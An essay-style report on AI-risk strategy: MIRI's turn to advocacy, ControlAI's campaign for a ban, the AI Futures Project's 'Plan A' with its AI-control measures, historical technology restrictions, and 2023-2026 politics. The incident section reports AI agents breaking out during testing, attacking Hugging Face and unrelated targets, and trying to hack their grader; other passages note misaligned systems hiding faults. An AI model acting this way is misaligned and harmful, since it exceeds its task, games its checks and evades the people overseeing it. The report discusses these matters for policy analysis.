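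The main product of the new strategy was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. It argues that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and proposes an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to one. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. Its admirers ranged from the actor Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. In January 2026, Representative Brad Sherman held up a copy in Congress.

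Reviewers were less easily persuaded. Kraus found the argument vivid but thought it left open how hard it is to align a superintelligence, whether a misaligned one would succeed in taking over, and what would happen before anyone built it. On the last question, he noted that society in the book's scenario fails to see the disaster coming. Hundreds of companies adopt a superhuman system without testing it properly, no meaningful regulation exists, and nobody suspects the AI of starting a plague that lasts for years.

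Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their online material that the public may become alarmed, but write that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". This is in tension with MIRI's strategy, which depends on people responding well to a warning. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that a calm explanation in advance works better than a disaster, or that campaigning is worth trying even if people usually respond badly. Still, anyone who accepts their view of how societies react to danger should expect less from the campaign.

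MIRI has kept trying new ways to reach people. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for news and analysis about AI, and reported that readers could buy the book in seven languages besides English. In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign called "donotaccept.ai", with a video intended for cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, rcc (2026) approved of MIRI investing in communication but doubted the video would convince anyone new to the subject, because it doesn't explain what superintelligence is or why it would be dangerous. rcc thought the emotional appeal would mostly persuade viewers that extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another reader thought the advertisement was fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

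### Whose success was it?

Few organisations have seen their field's public standing change as much as MIRI did between 2023 and 2026. In autumn 2026, Aaron Scher of MIRI wrote, in a statement its leaders endorsed, that the danger MIRI had warned of for over two decades had only recently become known in the policy world. It is hard to say how much of this change MIRI caused.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien, reviews the year since the book appeared. Much of it describes the behaviour of AI systems and the companies that built them. In the spring, Anthropic found that one of its models could hack about as well as a nation state. By July, agents that had broken loose within OpenAI were hacking other companies. These events would probably have alarmed people even if MIRI had stayed in research, though the book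 may have helped some readers understand them.

The largest rise in attention came after 9 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he had left because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days and rose further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Thiergart had expected more from people inside the labs than from public campaigning, and lab insiders were behind the most visible events of that month. MIRI may have influenced some of them over the years, but nobody has measured how much.

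No one can observe what MIRI's researchers would have discovered if it had kept funding alignment research. Most of the evidence about its leaders' reasons and results comes from the leaders themselves. The 2020 decision to give up on the engineering programme rested largely on the judgement of two people, and two others might have interpreted the same evidence differently.

More attention hasn't made MIRI's president, Nate Soares, optimistic. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that in the autumn of 2026 he still thought humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left. Someone could reasonably believe this and still think the move to policy was right, if the alternative was worse.

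Coxon contacted Soares a day or two before resigning, and Soares advised him to consider staying at Anthropic and organising his colleagues. Coxon resigned anyway, and Soares later said he was "super glad" that Coxon had ignored him. Soares had spent three years on full-time advocacy and was one of the people who knew most about it, but he still misjudged which of the two actions would do more for his cause.

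## Case histories: others who judged alignment hard

MIRI's leaders gave up on a technical solution and, a few years later, turned to politics. Others who share much of their pessimism have chosen differently. Connor Leahy ran an alignment company before he became a full-time campaigner for a ban on superintelligence. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project want the United States and China to slow AI for about a decade so that alignment research can catch up. Some researchers who think alignment is or may be very hard still work on it directly.

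### From Conjecture to ControlAI

Leahy first became known for building language models. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, which released some of the earliest large open-source models. In March 2022 he started Conjecture, a company in London, with Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour. The next month, Conjecture announced that it aimed to "scale alignment research". Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

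He began campaigning while that research was still under way. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That September he spoke to the House of Lords about extinction risk. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit in November, he was working with the nonprofit ControlAI to persuade governments to pause the development of human-level general AI. Conjecture had meanwhile replaced its first research agenda with "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in ways people can follow. In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was coming to an end and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had been advising, as its US director.

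So he did both jobs for about three years, which makes his case a weaker test of the inference than MIRI's. A start-up can also close for reasons unrelated to how hard alignment is.

His reasons are clearer than the timing. While still at Conjecture, he argued in a talk at MIT that research into the inner workings of models would probably do more harm than good by default. In his 2026 essay *You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he argues more broadly that developers can never know how far they are from being able to build a safe superintelligence, and that a ban would give them time to close that gap. Leahy allows that a wiser civilisation might be able to estimate the gap in advance, or learn enough from small experiments, but he thinks it is a fantasy to plan as if we lived in one.

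Leahy's ban would therefore give people time to find a technical solution, much as MIRI's draft treaty would. It would also have to last a long time. If nobody can measure the gap, officials can't tell when to lift the ban and would have to wait until somebody learned how.

He also rejects infeasibility, the usual reason for asking for less. In 2023 he and Alfour criticised people who told them that stopping AI progress would be great but wasn't feasible, and who therefore argued in public only for smaller measures. Their complaint is reasonable if officials judge feasibility partly by what experts ask for. When experts all hold back because the others do, a ban looks more extreme than it would if they said what they thought.

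### The case for prohibition

ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation, warns that it could arrive before 2030, and calls for a worldwide ban. The group reports briefing more than 400 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany since November 2024. More than 125 British lawmakers and more than 30 Canadian ones support its campaign. In the United States, where Leahy leads the work, ControlAI has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. However, a briefing takes an hour of a politician's time, which is far less than a country would give up under a ban.

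ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, admits in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that a ban would at least mean slowing general-purpose AI significantly and giving up economic and military advantages. Supporters of the ban would also need expensive rewards and penalties to bring in reluctant countries. ControlAI thinks politicians will accept these sacrifices only if pressure seems to come from many directions, because they can ignore or even purge a single small faction. It also wants people to worry specifically about extinction from superintelligence, since it thinks awareness of other AI problems isn't enough and can do harm.

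In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour oppose a ban on new data centres in the United States, although it could slow AI down. They object that a ban doesn't address the danger directly and that people could still build dangerous AI.

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act without waiting for another warning shot, meaning a visible but limited AI failure that changes what people believe about larger risks. This advice makes most sense if systems hide their faults, like the factory planner in the earlier example. If failures become more visible as systems improve, waiting is less dangerous.

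In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published three weeks before Miotti's article, Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. The pause fits Leahy's argument better than the permanent ban, because he thinks people might one day build superintelligence safely. But a later Congress could repeal the ban, so the difference may be small in practice.

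### AI 2040: Plan A

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, is as gloomy about the present course as many people who want a ban. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he says that alignment is probably solvable, but that "we are not going to solve these problems in time". He thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. He doubts that developers can simply fix each fault as it appears, because misaligned systems may hide their faults. He also expects that developers will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design.

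His team published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the deal would work without either country having to trust the other. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and a few factories make them. They then trace the existing chips, most of which are in data centres too big to hide. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors can monitor the other. The authors estimate that this would account for 98.5% of all chips. Each government would still regulate its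 own companies, and other countries would join later.

The deal also requires companies to publish how they train their models and what they do in their research clusters. Under the plan, if the deal collapsed, governments would destroy the data centres built since it began, so that a new race would start with roughly as much hardware as there was before the deal. The team proposes this to address the "dry tinder" worry, but destroying its newest data centres is a lot to ask of a government just when it thinks a rival is cheating.

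#### Why 2040?

Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. As with the long halts discussed earlier, the agreement might fall apart, and chips and algorithms would keep improving until university-grade hardware could train a dangerous system. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its computing power could probably use it to reach a decisive lead, though by the scenario's calculation this would take more than a decade. Alexander also points out, as the scenario does not, that a long delay prolongs the danger from things AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

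These considerations suggest a limit of a few decades, not 2040 exactly. The authors regard the date as provisional, and Rodriguez and Cox report that the plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment is still unsolved. Alexander would accept a wait until 2100 for superintelligence itself if well-aligned AI systems were by then guarding against the other dangers. So the plan is closer to an open-ended halt than its title suggests.

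#### What alignment research does with the time

In the early 2030s the two countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers then put very large numbers of these systems to work on alignment, without assuming the systems are trustworthy.

At first, safety depends mainly on control, which means preventing a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Astral Codex Ten describes data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out over the network would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the researchers' systems do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers deliberately build some misaligned systems to learn what such systems would try. Nobody expects these precautions to contain a superintelligence, so the pause comes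 before anyone builds one.

The guarded systems first help make AI that will do honest alignment research. If that works, tens of billions of researcher-years can go into the rest of the problem. In the best case, this work replaces today's machine-learning systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and proves that it is aligned, or at least that it will accept correction. People also debate which values an aligned system should have and whose orders it should follow. Around 2040, once they are very sure of the result, they give aligned AI systems the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Elected and other human leaders keep control of ordinary policy.

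Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. He finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years. Almost all the hope in Plan A therefore depends on getting the first trustworthy AI researchers.

#### The odds

Plan A is a pessimist's plan. The authors give something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if it does. He compares it to Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but considers every alternative worse. He puts the risk above 50% on the present course. For each percentage point of probability that campaigners shift from that course to Plan A, the risk of catastrophe would therefore fall by at least 0.35 points.

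Alexander thinks Plan A could also appeal to people who want faster progress, since it includes a cure for cancer by 2035 and the fastest economic growth in history. A ban offers them nothing comparable, so Plan A might win support more easily, but it would also give many more people a stake in continuing AI development.

### The objection from people who want a longer halt

The main complaint is that Plan A stops too little research. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter predicted that researchers would probably discover and publish a way to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make control over large data centres useless. He proposed criminal penalties for spreading advanced AI knowledge, similar to those that protect nuclear secrets, and would prefer to dissolve the labs. He puts the chance of extinction or permanent loss of control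 at 98% if the labs carry on roughly as they have.

Kokotajlo replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to harsher measures if the political will appeared. The scenario does try to slow how fast algorithms improve. Another commenter estimated that about 90% of such improvement depends on large amounts of computing power, in which case a small, poorly funded group is unlikely to find the fatal shortcut. Secrecy between two governments would also leave both holding the dangerous method, and either could run it without the other knowing. The objector admitted that he would still put the probability of extinction within three years at 95% in that case, but he wanted the delay anyway because it would leave time for "some miracle".

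A staff member at Lightcone, which runs the forum LessWrong, worked on the scenario for months and still preferred a halt of more than 25 years. He also suggested reversing Plan A's priorities, so that governments would severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. He thought this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years.

How long a halt needs to last depends on how fast research goes during it and how likely it is to collapse. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that alignment takes five steps in sequence, each with a 10% chance of completion in any year, and that an agreement has a 5% chance of collapsing in any year. Each step then has a two in three chance of being finished before the agreement collapses, and the chance that all five are is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. If AI makes every step five times faster, this rises to 62%. It is also 62% if research stays slow but the agreement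 becomes five times less likely to collapse. So two people who agree about how hard alignment is can still disagree about whether to favour Plan A or a long halt, because one trusts AI to do the research and the other trusts treaties to hold.

### Staying in technical work

*Why ASI alignment is hard* (2026) defends alignment research by asking readers how likely superintelligence would have to be within 50 years to justify the work. Its author suspects that the true probability is higher than whatever figure readers pick. This is a good argument for having an alignment field, but it doesn't help someone choose between alignment and governance, because the same probability would also justify work on a treaty.

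Hubinger, at Anthropic, has a more specific reason. He thinks current models look fairly well aligned because developers haven't yet faced the hardest parts of the problem, such as supervising systems smarter than the people in charge of them. Researchers can prepare by making small models misaligned on purpose and testing whether a proposed training method would have prevented the misalignment. He thinks alignment may be as hard as the Apollo programme, which enough skilled people were able to complete, and this approach suits a problem of that kind.

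Carlsmith, also at Anthropic, takes the worst case more seriously, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades, which is a reason to do technical work. If a pause lasts only a few years, somebody needs to make progress on alignment before it ends. Carlsmith wants restraint, as Leahy does, and they disagree mainly about what to expect from slowing down.

Seth Herd's writing shows the disagreement about feasibility most clearly, though he is less certain than the others that alignment is very hard. He thinks people probably shouldn't build superintelligence, "or at least not this fast", but adds, "But it looks like we're going to." When an opponent of building general AI called abstaining the easy way to be safe, Herd asked for a plan to persuade everyone else. He prefers to work on an easier technical target than giving an AI good values. The system would only have to understand what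 its user means and check when it is unsure, while the user decides what to aim for. One critic answered that he would rather see humanity wiped out than ruled by corrupt elites with obedient superhuman AI. Herd has a kinder view of human nature, so this disagreement is more about people than about technology.

Someone can even want the labs closed and still want alignment research to continue. The commenter who gave 98% odds of disaster approved of theorists such as John Wentworth, who has never worked for an AI company. He thought their kind of research would need hardly any computing power for decades, so having fewer chips would hold back the labs without slowing the theorists. Under Plan A, by contrast, computing power keeps growing and AI systems do most of the alignment research.

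### Why they chose differently

Their odds on alignment explain surprisingly little about what they favour. Kokotajlo and Leahy both expect the present course to fail, but Kokotajlo proposes a decade of intensive alignment research by AI systems, while Leahy campaigns for a ban. Herd and Leahy would both prefer slower AI development, but Herd doesn't expect it to happen. A credible plan for stopping AI would presumably do more to change Herd's mind about where to work than another failed alignment technique would. Kokotajlo might favour a longer halt if he came to think an agreement could last fifty years.

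Skills and positions also matter in choosing what to work on. Leahy had spoken to legislators for years before campaigning became his main job, and Hubinger already had a research team. Kokotajlo's requests don't require people to change professions. He asks people who understand hardware to build devices for checking that a deal is being kept, and people in policy to pursue smaller measures such as tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

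It is hard to tell how much people's work has shaped their beliefs rather than the other way around. Anthropic pays Hubinger and Carlsmith and makes its money from the models they worry about, while ControlAI raises money by warning of extinction. Their arguments may still be right, but a newcomer without a research team or a list of supportive legislators should give more weight to their reasons than to their choices.

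## Historical comparison: earlier attempts to restrict dangerous technology

Some pessimists stay in alignment research because they think governance is just as hopeless. In 2022 Yudkowsky challenged anyone who hoped to stop dangerous AI through policy to first win a ban on gain-of-function research on pathogens, and only "then move on to much harder problems like AGI" (human-level general AI). He argued that they would gain useful experience if they succeeded and find out sooner that their optimism was foolish if they failed.

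### Replies to the challenge

*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* objected that there probably wasn't time to solve the easier problem first, and that nobody had told alignment researchers to wait until they had solved an easy version of their own problem. In the discussion below it, one participant pointed out that people in AI safety had put so little effort into a gain-of-function ban that they wouldn't have won one even if it were 20 times easier than alignment.

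A commenter defending the challenge compared it to MIRI's habit of starting with simplified versions of alignment. A campaign against gain-of-function research would meet many of the same obstacles as one against AI, so failing at it would be informative. The commenter conceded that the AI campaign could succeed without it.

Elsewhere, another commenter argued that gain-of-function research is in one way harder to restrict than AI. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, had overseen the field for decades and didn't like listening to outsiders. AI had no such agency to defend it, and officials kept asking experts what to do. The argument was reasonable in 2022, although AI companies can defend their interests without an agency's help.

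The record at the time supported Yudkowsky's view. The US government had paused funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017, but even a pandemic that might have started in a laboratory hadn't led to a ban. One commenter thought this was because a few scientists had their careers at stake, while most voters hardly thought about the subject. Another recalled that the NIH had kept funding a leading coronavirus researcher during the pause by deciding that his work didn't count as gain-of-function. AI companies might similarly escape a ban on general AI by calling their systems tools.

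### What has happened since

In May 2024 the White House announced that more pathogen experiments would need special review. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes the change to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded research in Wuhan, and notes that the rules were narrower than a proposal from the year before.

Those rules never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before they were due to start, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also called for an end to federal funding of "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and for its suspension in the United States. The NIH suspended more than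 40 awards. Treatment Action Group, a campaign organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them.

Officials then missed their deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had advised the NIH on the new policy, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late.

The new federal policy on high-risk life science research bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that is meant to produce, produces or has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, weakening the effect of vaccines and recreating an extinct virus (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Research that merely has the potential to produce such outcomes can still receive funding if an independent panel decides that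 it falls outside the ban. The lawyer Baer (2026), in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, expects the distinction between these two kinds of research to be critical. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the projects that researchers declare harmless each year, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

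This is still well short of the ban Yudkowsky asked for. It is one government's decision about its own funding, and a later president could reverse it without Congress. Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’* reports that Senator Rand Paul has introduced bills several times to create an independent agency to review risky projects. Institutions that receive federal money must also report dangerous research they fund from other sources, but CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the government has left further rules on private research to a working group. Oversight may be weaker in other countries. Wolinetz (2024) told a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research was arguably already the most rigorous in the world.

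Supporters of stricter control don't agree that the policy is good, either. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has campaigned for tighter rules, thinks officials could apply it in ways that range from too permissive to too restrictive.

Even so, anyone who took the absence of a gain-of-function ban in 2022 as proof that governments can't stop dangerous research was too confident. One participant in the 2022 discussion imagined a ban arriving after eight years, and the largest part of one arrived in the United States after about four. This is much weaker evidence that AI campaigners could bring about a ban. *Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans* mentions vague plans to campaign for a gain-of-function ban as practice, but a pandemic and a change of president seem to have been the main causes of the US restrictions.

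### Technologies that people held back

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) accused people in AI safety of a double standard, saying they met huge technical difficulties with huge efforts but treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. She was unsure whether any particular attempt to slow AI would be wise, but she claimed that slowing AI isn't obviously harder than designing a safe superintelligence before somebody else builds a dangerous one.

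She also listed valuable technologies that people had held back because of worries about safety or ethics. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Biologists organised their own moratorium on early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Countries barely pursue human genetic modification, although it might make them more competitive and they have never explicitly agreed to hold back.

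Grace concludes that economic pressure is weaker than people think. Useful inventions can go undeveloped for years even when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time.

Countries may not need a treaty if each has its own reasons to hold back. Grace points out that almost nobody eats sand, though no agreement forbids it. If building superintelligence would kill its builders, accurate information might be enough to stop most of them. But few people are that pessimistic, and it may take only one government or company that expects to survive to build it.

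She also disputes the common worry that officials understand AI too poorly to regulate it. She argues that officials need to understand one kind of research to speed it up, but can slow down a whole field without much understanding. The suspended tuberculosis grants support her argument, though they also show that careless rules can do harm.

Grace's list is long but gives little detail on each case. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on longer studies of three of them by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

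| Technology | What was at stake | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate) | $1–10 trillion a year in benefits, for $1–10 billion a year in costs | Opposition from climate scientists and activists, even to small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | National bans, and US safety rules that made plants about ten times as expensive to build |
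| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Covid vaccines perhaps more than a month sooner | Medical ethics, enforced by review boards |

AI Impacts gives several reasons why restraint lasted. People blame regulators who approve something harmful but rarely credit them for approving something useful, so regulators lean towards refusing. Restrictions can also keep a technology unattractive. For example, because companies built fewer nuclear plants, they learned less about building them cheaply and safely.

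But a large benefit to society doesn't always give any particular person or company a strong incentive to pursue it, and AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own examples. Pfizer might have saved many lives by releasing its vaccine two months earlier without earning much more. AI companies can sell what they build, so they have much more to lose from a halt than these sums suggest.

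### Four international cases

None of those three technologies set rival armies against each other. International agreements on weapons are closer to the AI case in that respect.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, ten years after Ireland first proposed restrictions at the United Nations and 23 years after the first bomb. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material. Inspectors missed a secret programme in Iraq that came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. Still, only nine countries had the bomb by 2025, while President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have it in the 1970s. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing until about 1986, whereas a halt to AI would have to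 bind those in the lead.

**Biological weapons.** Britain proposed a ban in 1969, and countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention less than three years later. It prohibits making and stockpiling such weapons but includes no inspections, which is partly why countries agreed to it so quickly. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. AI Impacts calls this research the best example of a government doing in secret what most people condemn. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

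After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many countries banned cloning people. United Nations talks on a binding treaty failed, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. No international body checks compliance. There is no confirmed case of a cloned person, which supports Grace's point that restraint can spread without a treaty. Determined individuals can still break norms like this one. A scientist in China went to prison for editing the genes of human embryos that became babies.

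**Ozone-depleting chemicals.** In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut production in the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. They then tightened the limits until they had banned most uses. Countries report their production, and scientists can check the reports by measuring the air. In 2018 such measurements showed that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

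Ozone is the most encouraging of the four, but companies could sell substitutes, and armies had little use for the chemicals. Frontier AI looks different:

| Technology | Commercial value | Military value | Visibility of violations | Who had to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Low | Very high | Partial: large plants, detectable tests | Most governments, but not the leading powers |
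| Biological weapons | Low | Disputed | Low: weapons work resembles ordinary research | All governments |
| Human cloning | Probably small | Almost none | Low until a birth | Laboratories and clinics in many countries |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | High, but with substitutes | Low | High: measurable in the air | Chemical companies, then all countries |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Very high | Mixed: visible data centres, hidden computations | A few leading companies and their governments first |

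The main advantage in restricting AI, compared with these cases, is that there are few leading developers. One commenter in the 2022 debate guessed that fewer than 20 Western companies would matter if building general AI cost more than a billion dollars. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that AI is in one respect harder to restrict than nuclear power. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and might recover its costs a few years later, so politicians who restrict AI give up benefits that voters and investors can already see.

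Visibility is harder to judge. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but AI Impacts notes that one training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine. If technical checks can't reveal the difference, which is a separate engineering question, a treaty on AI might be as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention, however many countries signed it.

A halt might also have to work better than any of the four agreements. Two nuclear power stations are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so a rule that prevents most of them removes most of the risk. But a single superintelligent system could cause a global disaster. People reasonably call non-proliferation a partial success, even though five countries besides the treaty's original five nuclear powers have acquired nuclear weapons (South Africa later dismantled its own). A halt on superintelligence might fail completely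 if five secret projects evaded it.

### How much a few cases can show

Researchers chose most of these examples because somebody showed restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects such cases, which is a sensible way to study how restraint works but can't show how often attempts at restraint succeed. A list of ten successes could come from 20 attempts or from 500. The four treaties here include one clear failure, but military value, inspections and substitutes all vary among them, so four cases are too few to separate their effects.

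These cases show that societies sometimes give up valuable technologies. They are weaker evidence that a halt is likely, because none of them stopped the leading powers from developing something both extremely profitable and militarily important. Putting the chance of a lasting halt at one in a thousand because "it has never happened" is probably too low, and putting it at one in two because of the ozone treaty is probably too high.

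These cases provide even less evidence about what one more advocate would add. The best evidence comes from geoengineering, where the editor of a major climate journal broke a taboo on research in 2006. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Evidently, one respected scientist could shift a small field, at least towards more research. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo could hold back AI in the same way, because so many people have built careers in it.

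## The political record on slowing AI, 2023 to 2026

People have been asking governments and AI companies to slow AI development since the spring of 2023. The responses are better evidence about the prospects for a halt than the ozone treaty or the bans on cloning, because they involve the same companies, profits and rival powers that a halt would have to restrain.

### 2023 to 2025

More than 30,000 people signed the March 2023 letter asking labs to pause for six months. No leading lab paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

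At first, governments took the danger seriously but did not limit how fast anyone developed AI. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The next month, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the AGORA policy database now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct.

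California's legislature passed a stronger measure, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it singled out the largest models regardless of how they were used. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents but, like SB 1047, does not require them to slow development.

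International summits moved away from safety too. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign a mild closing declaration, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* describes a plan to remove regulations and consider states' attitudes to AI when awarding funding, but also to prioritize interpretability research and safety evaluations. In 2025, then, Washington was more willing to support technical safety work than restraint.

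In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, but the heads of the leading labs did not. By the end of 2025, the only rules that had plausibly slowed a frontier developer were American chip export controls, which were meant to hold back China.

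### The incidents and the September weekend

Starting in July 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of incidents in which their agents had broken into outside systems. In the worst incident, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the agents as acting like a fanatically devoted collective. They attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Berkowitz reports that in August OpenAI said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns.

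Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September brought the subject to a much wider public. Amodei published his essay three days later and gave two reasons for slowing down. He said that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The Hugging Face attack had also convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

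He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, with nearly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

His competitors broadly agreed within a day, even though his proposal might cost them money. Altman promised to admit evaluators as well, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026).

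They did not agree to a halt, though. Altman said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) take time and money. He and Amodei both wanted companies to make some sacrifice for safety, but neither said how much.

Amodei also explained why he hadn't supported a pause in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers would have had little to do with the extra time. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is the argument, discussed earlier, for waiting to slow AI until research is most productive. It doesn't support the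 view that alignment needs decades of theory first, since on that view extra time in 2023 would have been just as valuable.

### From banning a few uses to pausing everything

Governments could agree to much less than a slowdown. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, set out the possible agreements that Amodei listed, from the easiest to the hardest:

1. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as producing biological weapons.
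2. Tests for dangerous capabilities before release, possibly run to the standards of a global body.
3. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves.
4. "Full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of development.

A ban on bioweapons would barely affect the pace of AI, and tests would slow it only when a model failed or had to wait for its results. Of the agreements meant to slow AI, the speed limit is the easiest. Amodei thinks a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares the idea to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent. A speed limit would be harder to verify than those treaties, because inspectors could count missile silos from the air but can't observe a company's use of AI in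 its own research that way.

MIRI's draft treaty is more demanding than the hardest item on this list, since it would stop dangerous research until alignment is solved. Success with the easier agreements would therefore be only weak evidence that governments would accept a halt. Those agreements could still help bring about a halt if inspectors and diplomats learned from them how to manage harder ones.

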